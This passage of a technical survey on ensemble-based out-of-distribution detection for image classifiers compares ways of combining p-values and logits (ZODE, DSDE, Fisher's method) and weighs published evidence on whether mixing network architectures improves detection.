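Storing the calibration scores takes some space, and every new image must pass through all $M$ networks. ZODE's formula for the p-value leaves out the two 1s in the formula above. An image that scores higher than every calibration image therefore gets a p-value of exactly zero, which makes little difference when the calibration set is large.

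### Independence and what happens without it

Xue and colleagues guarantee the false-alarm rate on the assumption that the members' scores on an ID picture are independent. Two members are enough to show why the rule works under that assumption. The detector accepts a picture if both p-values are above $\alpha/2$ and at least one is above $\alpha$. The probability that both are above $\alpha/2$ is $(1-\alpha/2)^2$. From this we subtract the cases where both lie between $\alpha/2$ and $\alpha$, which have probability $(\alpha/2)^2$:

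$$\left(1-\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^2 - \left(\frac{\alpha}{2}\right)^2 = 1-\alpha$$

The false-alarm rate is therefore exactly $\alpha$. The proof by Xue and colleagues contains a mistake, since its formula gives an impossible acceptance probability of 1.85 for two members at $\alpha = 0.05$. But the guarantee is a standard result for independent p-values, which Magesh and colleagues also cite.

Real networks' scores are seldom independent, because a blurred or badly lit photo of a dog is likely to get unusual scores from all of them. If all five members gave identical p-values, only the last limit would matter, and the false-alarm rate would again be 5%. Xue and colleagues note that the rule's guarantee also holds under certain kinds of positive dependence. In the worst case, though, dependence could multiply the false-alarm rate by $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/M$. With five members, this factor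 is 2.28, which would raise the rate from 5% to 11.4%.

Dividing every limit by this factor guarantees the false-alarm rate however the scores depend on each other. Magesh and colleagues also divide by $1 + \epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is a small safety margin for an unlucky calibration set. A smaller margin requires a larger calibration set. Even without the margin, the five limits in the example fall to between 0.0044 and 0.022, and the picture no longer triggers an alarm. In tests on CIFAR-10 and house numbers, they found that the false-alarm rate stayed within their bound, in some cases well below it. Like Dadalto and colleagues, they combined several scores from one network, so their experiments do not measure how strongly the scores of different architectures depend on each other.

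Dependence does more damage to Fisher's method, which Dadalto and colleagues use to combine p-values:

$$F(x) = -2\sum_{m=1}^{M} \ln p_m(x)$$

For five independent members, the threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate is 18.3. The picture in the example has a value of 22.2, so it would be flagged. If the five members were identical, however, the same threshold would flag 16% of ID pictures, and a 5% rate would require a threshold of 30.0. Dadalto and colleagues adjust the threshold with Brown's correction, which estimates the effect of correlation from the mean and variance of $F$ on ID pictures. The correction does not change the ranking of pictures, so AUROC stays the same. In their ResNet-50 test, Fisher's method had a mean AUROC of 89.8%, compared with 89.2% for Simes' method.

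P-values also become dependent when a detector tests many pictures against the same calibration set, because an unusual set affects all of them. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that this dependence can invalidate Fisher's method and calls the validity of the Benjamini–Hochberg rule in this case "not obvious".

A designer with enough ID images can avoid most of these assumptions by calibrating twice. The designer uses the first calibration set to convert each member's scores into p-values, then computes the combined score on a second set and chooses the threshold at which the detector accepts 95% of those images. This works with Simes' method, Fisher's method or a plain average, and it accounts for any correlation between members.

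### ZODE on CIFAR-10

The seven members of Xue and colleagues' CIFAR-10 ensemble were five ResNets with 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers, a DenseNet, and a second ResNet-18, this one trained with a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together in feature space. Every member used the nearest-neighbour distance with $k = 50$. The table gives FPR95 in per cent for four of the members and for ZODE, which accepted 94.96% of ID images. The average covers the first five datasets.

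| Detector | SVHN | LSUN | iSUN | Textures | Places365 | Average | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 27.97 | 18.50 | 24.68 | 26.74 | 47.95 | 29.17 | 52.24 |
| ResNet-50 | 17.31 | 7.10 | 17.32 | 20.85 | 41.35 | 20.79 | 47.14 |
| DenseNet | 10.22 | 7.90 | 10.87 | 20.78 | 50.14 | 19.98 | 49.43 |
| ResNet-18, contrastive | 2.42 | 1.78 | 20.06 | 8.09 | 22.82 | 11.03 | 38.83 |
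| ZODE, seven members | 2.12 | 1.50 | 5.48 | 0.16 | 9.91 | 3.83 | 18.29 |

ZODE reduced the average FPR95 from 11.03% for the best member to 3.83%, and from 38.83% to 18.29% with CIFAR-100 as near-OOD data. The gains were largest on iSUN, Textures, Places365 and CIFAR-100, and very small on SVHN (house numbers) and LSUN, where the contrastive ResNet-18 was already good.

The score mattered more than the number of networks. With the softmax probability instead of the nearest-neighbour distance, ZODE's average FPR95 was 37.05%, worse than the 29.17% of a single ResNet-18 trained with the ordinary loss and using the distance score. With the energy score, ZODE's average FPR95 was 25.21%. The training loss also had a large effect. Contrastive training cut the ResNet-18's FPR95 by 18 points, twice the gap between the best and worst of the six networks trained with the ordinary loss.

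### DSDE: estimating how many members see an ID picture

The Benjamini–Hochberg limits allow for a picture that looks in-distribution to all members. If the picture clearly looks strange to some of them, the limits are stricter than necessary. *DSDE* (DOS-Storey-based Detector Ensemble; Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) therefore estimates the share $\pi_0$ of members to which the picture looks in-distribution and divides each limit by it.

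The estimate comes from the sorted p-values. Members to which the picture looks in-distribution should have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while the others should have p-values close to 0. DSDE looks for the point where the low p-values end and the evenly spread ones begin. In the experiments, it chose the rank $i$ that maximises

$$d(i) = \frac{p_{(2i)} - 2p_{(i)}}{i}$$

Suppose five members give p-values of 0.02, 0.03, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8. The formula gives −0.01 for $i = 1$ and 0.22 for $i = 2$, so the break comes after the second p-value. Three of the five p-values, or 60%, are above 0.03. If p-values were evenly spread, only 97% of them would be above 0.03, so DSDE divides the 60% by 0.97, which gives $\pi_0 = 0.62$. This raises the second limit from 0.02 to 0.032, so the p-value of 0.03 now triggers an alarm for a picture that ZODE would have accepted.

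The final formula in *DSDE* multiplies by 0.97 instead of dividing by it. This is probably a misprint, since multiplying would loosen the limits even for ordinary ID pictures and cause more false alarms than Geng and colleagues report.

On CIFAR-10, with the same seven designs and training losses as ZODE, DSDE had an average FPR95 of 3.31%, compared with 3.83% for the Benjamini–Hochberg rule. DSDE accepted 94.91% of ID images, and the Benjamini–Hochberg rule accepted 94.96%. The gain is small, and Geng and colleagues chose the method's settings to bring ID acceptance close to 95%. Looser limits also weaken the guarantee, because with so few p-values the estimate of $\pi_0$ will sometimes be too low by chance. On CIFAR-100, six members had an average FPR95 of 41.28%, compared with 48.75% for the DenseNet alone.

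### CIFAR-10 scores that look too independent

Geng and colleagues list the percentage of ID images that several rules accepted on CIFAR-10. These figures look strange beside what each rule would accept if the seven members' p-values were fully independent or all identical, which is easy to calculate.

| Flag a picture if | Independent | Identical | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any p-value is 0.05 or less | 69.8 | 95.0 | 69.9 |
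| The Bonferroni rule is met | 95.1 | 99.3 | 95.1 |
| At least four p-values are 0.05 or less | 99.98 | 95.0 | 99.98 |

All three observed values match those expected under full independence. Xue and colleagues likewise report 69.89% for the first rule. Yet networks trained on the same images tend to make the same classification errors, so they should also give unusual distance scores to some of the same images.

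The misses on Places365 also look independent. If they were, multiplying the seven members' FPR95 values would give the share of pictures that all seven miss. The product is 0.13%, and Xue and colleagues observed 0.14%. On iSUN, the product is 0.001% but the observed share is 0.53%, so the members missed many of the same pictures. When Geng and colleagues expanded their ensemble to 18 networks, FPR95 on Places365 fell to 0% and AUROC reached 100%, while FPR95 on LSUN rose slightly.

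An evaluation error could produce this pattern. For example, if each network processed the pictures in a different order, the detector might combine p-values from different pictures. The published figures aren't enough to tell whether this happened. The two papers are also not independent checks, because they share three authors and nearly all their single-network results. The large gains on Places365 need to be reproduced before designers rely on them.

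### ZODE on ImageNet

The ImageNet ensemble mixed more designs. It had a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss, a ResNeXt-101 (a ResNet variant with parallel branches in each block) and three versions of Swin V2, a vision transformer that processes the image in local windows. The table gives FPR95 in per cent.

| Detector | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
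| ResNet-50, contrastive | 30.18 | 48.99 | 59.15 | 15.55 | 38.47 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 15.24 | 56.06 | 61.74 | 26.06 | 39.78 |
| Swin V2-B256 | 9.11 | 58.16 | 58.66 | 41.24 | 41.79 |
| Swin V2-B384 | 5.65 | 49.59 | 52.27 | 38.37 | 36.47 |
| Swin V2-L256 | 6.98 | 52.43 | 53.81 | 39.26 | 38.12 |
| ZODE, five members | 5.01 | 48.87 | 53.96 | 4.57 | 28.10 |

ZODE averages 28.10%, compared with 36.47% for its best member, Swin V2-B384, but the whole gain comes from Textures. Over the other three datasets, ZODE averages 35.9% and Swin V2-B384 averages 35.8%. Swin V2-B384 did better on Places, with 52.27% against ZODE's 53.96%. The convolutional networks were much better than the transformers on Textures and worse on iNaturalist, so the ensemble mainly protected against choosing a network with a particular weakness. This is useful when the designer doesn't know what kind of OOD input to expect.

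These members' scores were clearly correlated. Flagging an image whenever any of the five members' p-values fell below 5% rejected 11.5% of ID images, about half of the 22.6% expected if the members were independent. Xue and colleagues also set ZODE's target acceptance rate to 93.5% so that it would accept about 95% of ID images in practice (the result was 94.89%). This adjustment needs only ID images and is reasonable as long as those images are not also used for the final test.

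The choice of neighbour count $k$ is a bigger concern. Xue and colleagues used $k = 1{,}000$ for the ResNet-50, but for each of the other four members they tried nine values between 100 and 5,000 and kept the one with the lowest FPR. Measuring FPR requires OOD images, and they do not say which they used. If these came from the four test datasets, the results for those members and for ZODE are too optimistic. On CIFAR-10, changing $k$ from 50 to 1 raised ZODE's average FPR95 only from 3.83% to 4.89%, but the effect may differ on ImageNet.

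The Benjamini–Hochberg rule ranked images only slightly better than simpler ways of combining the p-values. On ImageNet, its average AUROC was 94.0%, compared with 93.5% for a majority vote and 93.2% for a plain average. The FPR figures are harder to compare because each rule accepted a different share of ID images. The plain average, for instance, accepted 97.4% of them and so missed more OOD images.

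Neither experiment shows what the differences in architecture contributed. The CIFAR-10 members also differ in depth and training loss. The ImageNet members differ in size, input resolution, training loss and training data, since the ResNeXt-101 was pretrained on a far larger set of images. Xue and colleagues did not test ensembles of seven DenseNets or five Swin V2 networks with different random seeds, so part or all of the gain could come from having more networks or from one well-chosen training method.

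### When to reset the threshold

A p-value compares a picture with the calibration images, so it is meaningful only while those images represent ordinary inputs. The designer has to recompute a member's calibration scores after retraining it, compressing it or changing how its input images are resized. Adding, removing or replacing a member can change the limits $k\alpha/M$ and the correlation between scores, so the designer also has to check the combined threshold. If the classifier learns a new class, the calibration set needs pictures of that class.

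Ordinary inputs can also change while the networks stay the same, for instance when a hospital buys a new scanner. People can check for this by regularly confirming a sample of inputs as in-distribution and counting how many the detector flags. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector should flag about 50 of 1,000 confirmed inputs. A count below 36 or above 64 is unlikely to be due to chance and suggests that the threshold needs resetting.

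The scores can give an earlier warning without labels. Dadalto and colleagues simulated a stream of increasingly corrupted ImageNet pictures and tracked the average score over the latest 64 pictures. Across 19 kinds of corruption, the average of their combined score had a mean correlation of 0.96 with the classifier's accuracy, which the monitoring system had no access to. The maximum softmax probability of the same network did equally well, so combining scores brought no advantage in this test.

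Such a warning does not show whether known classes have changed in appearance or new classes have arrived, so recalibrating automatically on recent inputs is risky. If 10% of them are OOD, a threshold that accepts 95% of all recent inputs accepts at least half of the OOD ones. Someone needs to check that new calibration images belong to the known classes.

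## Varying the architecture on the same training data

ZODE's ImageNet pool combined convolutional networks with transformers, but its members also differed in size, training loss and training data. Researchers have to keep everything else the same to measure the effect of architecture alone.

### A test that isolates architecture

A fair test would meet five conditions:

- All networks train on the same pictures with the same loss and the same augmentation.
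- The mixed-architecture and same-architecture ensembles have equally many members and cost about the same to run.
- The designs are about equally accurate on ID pictures and about equally good at detecting OOD ones.
- Researchers train each design with several random seeds, so that they can tell an effect of architecture from luck.
- They compare the mixed ensemble with its best member and with a same-architecture ensemble of the best design.

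Mixing designs helps only if the mixed ensemble beats an equally large ensemble of the best design. Suppose three designs have AUROCs of 84%, 86% and 90%, and an ensemble with one network of each reaches 91%. It beats every member, but if three networks of the best design reach 92% together, mixing has lowered the AUROC by one percentage point. A comparison with three networks of the weakest design would have shown a gain instead.

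In a simple version of the test, the researcher takes an ensemble of several copies of one design and replaces one copy with a network of another design that detects OOD pictures equally well by itself. If the ensemble's AUROC reliably rises, the new network must be making different detection errors.

Two studies each meet only part of this standard. *Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift* (Zaidi, Zela and colleagues, 2020) has careful controls but measures classification. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) measures OOD detection but reports only one mixed pair for each training set.

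### The argument from common failures

The case for mixing designs comes from safety engineering, where engineers use different designs for the redundant parts of cars and aircraft so that one fault is less likely to disable all of them. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch apply this argument to neural networks in *Assessing the Impact of Diversity on the Resilience of Deep Learning Ensembles*. They warn that having separate teams work independently is not enough, because programs written this way for the same task tend to fail on the same inputs.

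They base the argument on a model by Littlewood and Miller. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the probability that a random program developed with method A fails on input $x$, and let $\theta_B(x)$ be the same for method B. If the teams work independently, the probability that one program of each kind fails on the same random input is

$$E[\theta_A\theta_B] = E[\theta_A]\,E[\theta_B] + \text{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B)$$

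For two programs developed with the same method, the covariance is the variance of $\theta_A$, which is never negative, so the programs fail together at least as often as they would if their failures were independent. With two different methods, the covariance can be negative, because inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for the other.

In an ensemble, the method corresponds to the architecture and training procedure, and each random seed produces a new program. Suppose that half of the OOD pictures show unknown animals and half show textures, and that two designs miss these shares:

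| Design | Animals missed | Textures missed | All OOD pictures missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 30% |
| B | 50% | 10% | 30% |

If networks trained from different seeds fail independently within each kind of picture, two copies of A both miss 13% of the OOD pictures, while A and B both miss 5%. If failures were fully independent, a pair would miss 9%. These miss rates apply to a detector that flags a picture when either network does, so the designer also has to count the false alarms of both. Among ZODE's ImageNet members, the convolutional networks similarly did better on Textures and the transformers did better on iNaturalist.

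The model predicts fewer shared failures only if the design choices are logically unrelated, lead to failures for different reasons, and leave neither method better than the other. The last requirement matches the third condition of the test.

The main objection is that the members share their training data. As Rosales and colleagues acknowledge, nobody chooses a network's decision rules directly. They result from the architecture, the data and the optimisation, and changing the architecture changes only one of the three. If nearly every dog in the training set stands on grass, a ResNet and a transformer can both learn that grass suggests a dog, and both may then confidently call a wolf on grass a dog. In the example, B would then tend to fail on the same inputs as A, and the two designs would miss 13% together, as two copies of A do. Hacohen and colleagues found that different designs learn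 the same images first, which makes this plausible.

There is also evidence that some errors depend on the architecture. *Exploring Diversity in Neural Architectures for Safety*, by Filipiuk and Singh, cites tests in which adversarial images made for a convolutional network lowered a transformer's accuracy by only a few points, and vice versa. The attacks did transfer between networks of the same family. However, adversarial attacks exploit tiny details of a network, and two architectures that differ in those details may still make the same mistake about grass.

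### Neural ensemble search

Zaidi and colleagues asked whether a computer can choose a set of architectures that work well together. Their method, neural ensemble search, looks for architectures within a search space, the set of networks it can choose from. They used two search spaces, both limited to convolutional networks.

In the DARTS space, the larger of the two search spaces, a network is a stack of eight small blocks called cells. Each cell has four intermediate nodes, and each node combines two earlier outputs. The search chooses the connections and one of seven operations for each, including convolutions of two sizes, pooling and passing the input on. This gives about $10^{18}$ possible architectures. The smaller space, NAS-Bench-201, has only 15,625, and its creators had already trained each one with three random seeds. Zaidi and colleagues could therefore look up the best design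 and compare their ensembles with copies of it.

The search first builds a pool of trained networks and then picks the members from it. The simpler version, NES-RS, fills the pool with random architectures. The other version, NES-RE, evolves them:

1. Train 50 random architectures as the starting population.
2. Select ten networks from the population that form a good ensemble, and choose one of them at random as the parent.
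3. Copy the parent's architecture with a small random change, such as a different operation on one connection, and train the result.
4. Add the new network to the population and remove the oldest one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the training budget runs out. The pool contains every network trained along the way.

Both versions choose the final members by forward selection, the same greedy procedure as for detectors, except that it minimises the loss of the ensemble's averaged prediction on validation images and stops at a fixed ensemble size. For CIFAR, the pool contained 400 networks and took 267 GPU hours to train.

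Forward selection weighs accuracy against diversity without measuring diversity separately. To analyse the result, Zaidi and colleagues calculated the **oracle loss**, the loss of an imaginary ensemble that always uses the member with the highest probability for the right class. If $\ell_m$ is the loss of member $m$ and $\ell_{\text{ens}}$ is the loss of the averaged prediction, then for every picture

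$$\min_m \ell_m \;\le\; \ell_{\text{ens}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \ell_m$$

Suppose one ensemble member gives the correct class a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.3. Their losses are 0.22 and 1.20, with a mean of 0.71. The averaged probability of 0.55 has a loss of 0.60, and the oracle loss, which is the lowest loss of any member on that input, is 0.22. When two ensembles have equally strong members on average, a lower oracle loss suggests that the members differ more. Oracle loss cannot measure how much members differ on OOD images, because those images have no correct class.

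The table gives the classification errors, in per cent, for ensembles of three networks from NAS-Bench-201. The "sampled design" is the best design a random search found with the same number of networks.

| Test pictures | Copies of the best design | Copies of the sampled design | NES-RS | NES-RE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.2 | 7.8 | 7.7 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, strongest corruption | 46.3 | 37.1 | 32.5 | 33.0 |
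| CIFAR-100 | 26.4 | 26.3 | 23.3 | 23.5 |
| CIFAR-100, strongest corruption | 69.9 | 64.5 | 59.7 | 60.0 |
| ImageNet, 120 classes, shrunken pictures | 49.9 | 50.5 | 48.1 | 47.9 |

On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, an ensemble of three copies of the best architecture beat both mixed ensembles. But on CIFAR-100, the mixed ensembles had an error rate about three percentage points lower, even though their members were weaker on average.

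The 14-point lead over the best design on corrupted CIFAR-10 images overstates the effect of mixing architectures, because neural ensemble search chose its members using corrupted validation images, though the types of corruption differed from those in the test. Zaidi and colleagues chose the sampled design in the same way, so the 4.6-point lead over it is a fairer comparison.

Varying the architecture in ensembles of ten networks from the larger DARTS space reduced error only slightly on uncorrupted images. NES-RE had an error of 9.4% on CIFAR-10, compared with 9.7% for the best of three same-architecture ensembles. The figures were 30.4% and 30.9% on CIFAR-100, and 37.0% and 37.5% on Tiny ImageNet. Under the strongest corruption, NES-RE's lead grew to 3.7 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 2.9 on CIFAR-100, but shrank to 0.3 on Tiny ImageNet.

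### What else could explain the gain

Selecting members from a large pool explains some but not all of the advantage of mixed ensembles in an experiment by Zaidi and colleagues on Tiny ImageNet. They trained many networks with the same architecture and used forward selection to choose the best ten. Selection improved the same-architecture ensembles, but both versions of neural ensemble search still had a lower loss with the same total of 400 trained networks. NES-RE had a lower loss even with 200.

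A further experiment compared architecture with other sources of variation. One ensemble used a single architecture with different learning rates and regularisation strengths. Another kept the cell fixed and changed only the network's depth and width. The table gives classification errors, in per cent, for ensembles of ten members.

| What varies | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, corrupted |
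|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seed only | 8.2 | 43.3 | 28.8 | 68.4 |
| Hyperparameters | 8.1 | 40.8 | 28.1 | 67.2 |
| Depth and width | 8.0 | 42.1 | 28.8 | 67.9 |
| Cell architecture (NES-RE) | 7.7 | 34.9 | 28.4 | 60.7 |

On ordinary CIFAR-100 images, changing the hyperparameters worked slightly better than changing the architecture, but the 0.3-point difference may be due to chance. On corrupted images, changing the cell clearly worked best. Changing only depth and width helped little in either case. This matters for pools like XEnsemble's on CIFAR-10, where most of the variety came from ResNets of different depths.

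Small changes to the cell may not help much either. Zaidi and colleagues made twenty variants of each of five architectures, each with one random change, and the variants made predictions similar to those of the original architecture.

Whether mixing architectures increases disagreement depends on which single design the mixed ensemble is compared with. "Neural Ensemble Search for Uncertainty Estimation and Dataset Shift" divides the members' average disagreement by their average error to correct for accuracy. On CIFAR-10, this ratio was 0.95 for NES-RS, the mixed ensemble, and 0.82 for copies of a design found by random search. Copies of AmoebaNet, a published design, also reached 0.95, but they were weaker networks, with an average loss of 0.55 compared with 0.49 for the NES-RS members.

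All these results concern classification, mostly under covariate shift. For OOD inputs, Zaidi and colleagues compared only the entropy of the predictions and did not report AUROC or FPR95. When trained on CIFAR-10, ensembles with mixed architectures had higher entropy on random noise than ensembles with a single architecture, but about the same entropy on house numbers. Higher entropy on noise improves detection only if the entropy on CIFAR-10 pictures doesn't rise as much.

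Forward selection also chooses networks to minimise the classification loss, which does not measure how well they detect unknown objects. A designer could instead use AUROC on separate validation datasets, as in greedy selection of detectors, and then test whether the search still selects mixed architectures.

### Mixed designs on corrupted pictures

Rosales and colleagues got less encouraging results with a wider range of designs. They trained 14 ImageNet classifiers, including convolutional networks, transformers and automatically designed networks, and tested all 364 possible groups of three. They averaged each group's logits and subtracted the best member's accuracy from the ensemble's. They repeated this on a newer set of ImageNet pictures and on pictures with four kinds of corruption, such as lines or water drops across the image.

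Many ensembles were less accurate than their best member when they averaged logits, and the vast majority were when they used a majority vote. Rosales and colleagues conclude that mixing architectures usually does not make an ensemble more resilient. Ensembles whose members disagreed most tended to gain least, and the members' average accuracy predicted the gain on corrupted images better than either of the two diversity measures tested.

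This probably reflects the problem of weak partners, since the 14 networks differed in accuracy as well as design. They also differed in their training settings, and the experiment included no groups of three copies of the best design. The results show that mixing designs without regard to accuracy works poorly, but how well-matched designs would perform remains untested here.

In a second experiment, Rosales and colleagues took 11 networks of similar size from one larger network based on a ResNet-50. The networks had similar accuracies, but the 165 groups of three barely improved on their best members. The networks were probably too similar, since they differed only in depth and width and had shared weights during training. Together, the two experiments show how hard it is to find networks that are equally strong but really different.

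Individual designs also differ greatly in how well they handle corruption, which can make mixing look useful when it isn't. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent, that Rosales and colleagues measured:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | ImageNet with lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 75.9 | 35.0 |
| ResNeXt-101 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 51.9 |
| Swin-tiny (transformer) | 28.3 | 81.3 | 55.3 |

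Replacing a ResNet-50 with a Swin-tiny would make almost any ensemble more accurate on these corrupted images, just because the Swin-tiny is 20 points more accurate on them by itself. The ResNeXt-101 is more accurate than the Swin-tiny on ordinary images but less accurate on corrupted ones, so matching the two models' accuracy on ordinary images would not make them equally accurate on corrupted ones.

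Rosales and colleagues also compared the predictions of one mixed group with those of three ResNet-50s trained to disagree. Their measure of disagreement is 0 when all members choose the same class and rises as their choices spread out. On misclassified images, the mixed group's disagreement rose from 0.51 for ordinary images to 0.77 for images with lines, and the ResNet-50s' rose from 0.46 to 0.69. The mixed group disagreed more in both cases, but the relative increase was about 50% for each group. The increase matters more than the level for a detector, so the mixed group had no advantage here. All these images showed known classes, so the result may not hold for new classes.

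### Pairing convolutional networks with transformers

Vision transformers are an obvious choice to combine with convolutional networks because the two process images so differently. Convolutions combine nearby pixels by design, while a transformer has to learn from the data how neighbouring patches are related.

Filipiuk and Singh tested whether this difference helps. They used two vision transformers, two ConvNeXts (modern convolutional networks) and two MLP-Mixers, which process image patches with ordinary fully connected layers. All six were trained first on the larger ImageNet-21k and then on ImageNet-1K. They averaged the class probabilities of two networks at a time. They count 30 ensembles, but the order of the two networks makes no difference, so only 15 are distinct.

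Across all corruptions, pairs of a ConvNeXt and a transformer kept the largest share of their original accuracy, followed by the pair of ConvNeXts and the pair of transformers. The MLP-Mixers were the weakest networks, and pairing one with a ConvNeXt or a transformer usually did slightly worse than the stronger family alone.

One comparison comes close to the swap described above. The larger ConvNeXt was the most accurate of the six networks on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but the smaller ConvNeXt did better when paired with a transformer than with the larger ConvNeXt. The less accurate partner was more useful because it had a different design, as the argument from common failures predicts.

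Filipiuk and Singh say a likely reason is that transformers and convolutional networks had different weaknesses in earlier tests. Transformers coped better with one type of blur but worse with strong changes in contrast.

The evidence is still limited. Each design appears only once, so the choice of random seed could account for some of the differences. The published networks may also have been trained with different settings. The two networks in each family differ in size, so no two networks with the same design could serve as a control. Filipiuk and Singh counted a prediction as correct if the right class was among the ten most probable, a lenient measure that reveals little about confidence. Like Rosales and colleagues, they tested accuracy on known classes rather than detection of new ones.

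### Varying only the activation function

A smaller change to the architecture is to vary only the activation function, which each unit applies to the sum of its inputs. The number of layers, the number of weights and the training data stay the same, so it is easy to match the members' compute, and there are few other explanations for a difference between them.

The idea is plausible because activation functions behave differently on unusually large values. When the input rises from 2 to 20, the output of the common ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, also rises from 2 to 20, while the output of tanh levels off, rising only from 0.96 to 1.00. Two networks could therefore fit the training pictures equally well and still respond differently to a picture that produces extreme values. But flattening large values may hide the signal that marks a picture as unusual, so the tanh network could be a weaker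 detector.

The search spaces in neural ensemble search vary operations and connections rather than activation functions, so its results do not establish the effect of varying activation functions. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) proposes detecting OOD inputs with a deliberately diversified ensemble. Its main example is estimating an aircraft's position on a runway, which involves predicting continuous quantities instead of classes, so results from it would be weak evidence about image classifiers.

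### How much copies of one design differ

Any claim about architecture needs a baseline for how much detection varies when only the random seed changes. Fang and colleagues provide one with five DenseNet-121s, trained on ImageNet-1K with different seeds and tested on the OOD datasets iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. The five models had nearly the same classification accuracy, between 74.3% and 74.5%.

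The copies differed considerably as detectors. Their FPR95 on iNaturalist ranged from 52.9% to 60.9% with the energy score, and from 46.6% to 84.7% with RankFeat, which removes the strongest component of a network's features before computing the score. Which score worked better also depended on the seed. One copy had an FPR95 of 53.3% with energy and 84.7% with RankFeat, while another had 60.9% with energy and 46.6% with RankFeat. Researchers who train one network of each design could easily mistake such differences for an effect of architecture.

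Fang and colleagues explain the variation using the loss landscape, which describes how a network's loss changes with its weights. Training with different seeds leads to separate low points, which they call modes. All have low loss on ID pictures, but their losses on OOD pictures can differ greatly.

They then combined several copies by averaging their logits, or their features for scores that need features. The table gives means over the four OOD datasets, in per cent.

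| Score | FPR95, one copy | FPR95, four copies | AUROC, one copy | AUROC, four copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 67.0 | 63.9 | 82.1 | 83.7 |
| Energy | 56.2 | 50.7 | 86.6 | 89.0 |
| GradNorm | 71.7 | 67.2 | 75.9 | 79.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 78.4 | 71.8 | 67.6 | 76.2 |
| RankFeat | 55.4 | 37.7 | 85.8 | 91.3 |

Combining four networks with the same architecture lowers FPR95 by 3 to 18 points, depending on the detection score. One of these scores, GradNorm, uses the size of the network's gradients. An ensemble of different architectures has to lower FPR95 by more than this to show that varying the architecture helps.

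Ensembling also helped a small vision transformer, T2T-ViT-14, whose FPR95 with the energy score fell from 67.3% for one network to 60.3% for two. Using two DenseNets instead of one lowered FPR95 by only half as much. A fair control for a DenseNet paired with a transformer would therefore include two transformers as well as two DenseNets.

Results also became more stable as the ensembles grew, but part of the published improvement comes from overlap between the ensembles. Fang and colleagues drew their ensembles of four from the same five networks, so any two different ensembles shared three members.

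Fang and colleagues also made ensembles by adding small random changes to the weights of one trained network. These ensembles improved classification and detection less than ensembles of separately trained copies did.

### Why averaging logits can work better than averaging scores

Xia and Bouganis averaged the members' energies, but averaging the logits before computing the energy has the advantage of registering when the networks confidently contradict each other. Suppose two networks output the logits (10, 0) and (0, 10). Each has an energy of about −10, so the mean energy is also about −10, which looks safely in-distribution. The averaged logits are (5, 5), which have a higher energy of about −5.7. If both networks had output (10, 0), the energy of the averaged logits would have stayed at about −10.

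The energy of the averaged logits is never lower than the members' average energy, because the function $\log\sum_k e^{f_k}$ is convex. The gap grows as the members' logits diverge, though adding the same constant to all of one member's logits doesn't change it.

Fang and colleagues compared their method, averaging logits, with ZODE's way of combining p-values, using the same four DenseNets and the energy score. Averaging logits gave an FPR95 of 50.6%, compared with 56.8% for ZODE, but the AUROCs were nearly equal at 89.0% and 88.7%. Some of the difference in FPR95 may come from the threshold, because with correlated members ZODE's rule tends to accept more than 95% of ID pictures and so misses more OOD ones. With the softmax probability instead of the energy score, ZODE had the higher AUROC, at 84.7% compared with 83.8%.

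Averaging is harder when the networks have different architectures. Two networks trained on the same classes produce the same number of logits, but one may produce larger values and dominate the average. Their feature vectors may also differ in length. A ResNet-18 feature vector has 512 numbers and one from the Wide ResNet used by Fang and colleagues has 640, so the two cannot be averaged to compute a single nearest-neighbour score.

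### Replacing a DenseNet with a ResNet

Fang and colleagues also averaged the logits of a ResNet-50 and a DenseNet-121 on ImageNet. They did not compare this mixed pair with a pair of DenseNets, but readers can do so from their published figures. They also paired the same DenseNet, here called DenseNet 1, with another DenseNet-121, here called DenseNet 2, which had almost the same average FPR95 as the ResNet-50. The table gives means, in per cent, over the four OOD datasets with the energy score.

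| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet 1 | 54.2 | 87.3 |
| DenseNet 2 | 57.4 | 86.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 57.6 | 87.0 |
| DenseNet 1 and DenseNet 2 | 52.2 | 88.3 |
| DenseNet 1 and ResNet-50 | 52.1 | 88.7 |

Both pairs outperform their best member by almost the same amount. The mixed pair's AUROC is about half a point higher than the other pair's, but the ResNet-50 alone also has a higher AUROC than DenseNet 2.

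On the individual datasets, the results followed the strength of the partner network, and the difference in architecture had little further effect. On iNaturalist, the ResNet-50 was the better partner by itself, and the mixed pair had the lower FPR95 (50.4% against 53.2%). On Textures, DenseNet 2 was better by itself, and the pair of DenseNets had the lower FPR95 (44.7% against 47.6%). On SUN and Places, the two partners were within 0.2 points of each other, and the mixed pair led by only 0.2 and 0.4 points.

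This is a single comparison, and ResNet and DenseNet are both convolutional networks with shortcuts. A transformer's errors might differ more from theirs. Still, the comparison measures OOD detection directly, with the same training classes, number of members and score, and it gives no reason to expect a large gain from varying the architecture.

On CIFAR-10, Fang and colleagues combined two unequal members, a ResNet-18 and a much larger Wide ResNet. Averaged over five OOD datasets, AUROC was 91.5% for the ResNet-18, 94.8% for the Wide ResNet and 95.3% for the pair. The pair did better than the Wide ResNet on three datasets, but worse on house numbers (95.6% against 96.4%) and slightly worse on LSUN. The FPR95 listed for the Wide ResNet on Textures, 8.5%, does not fit its AUROC of 92.1% and is probably a misprint, so AUROC is the safer measure here.

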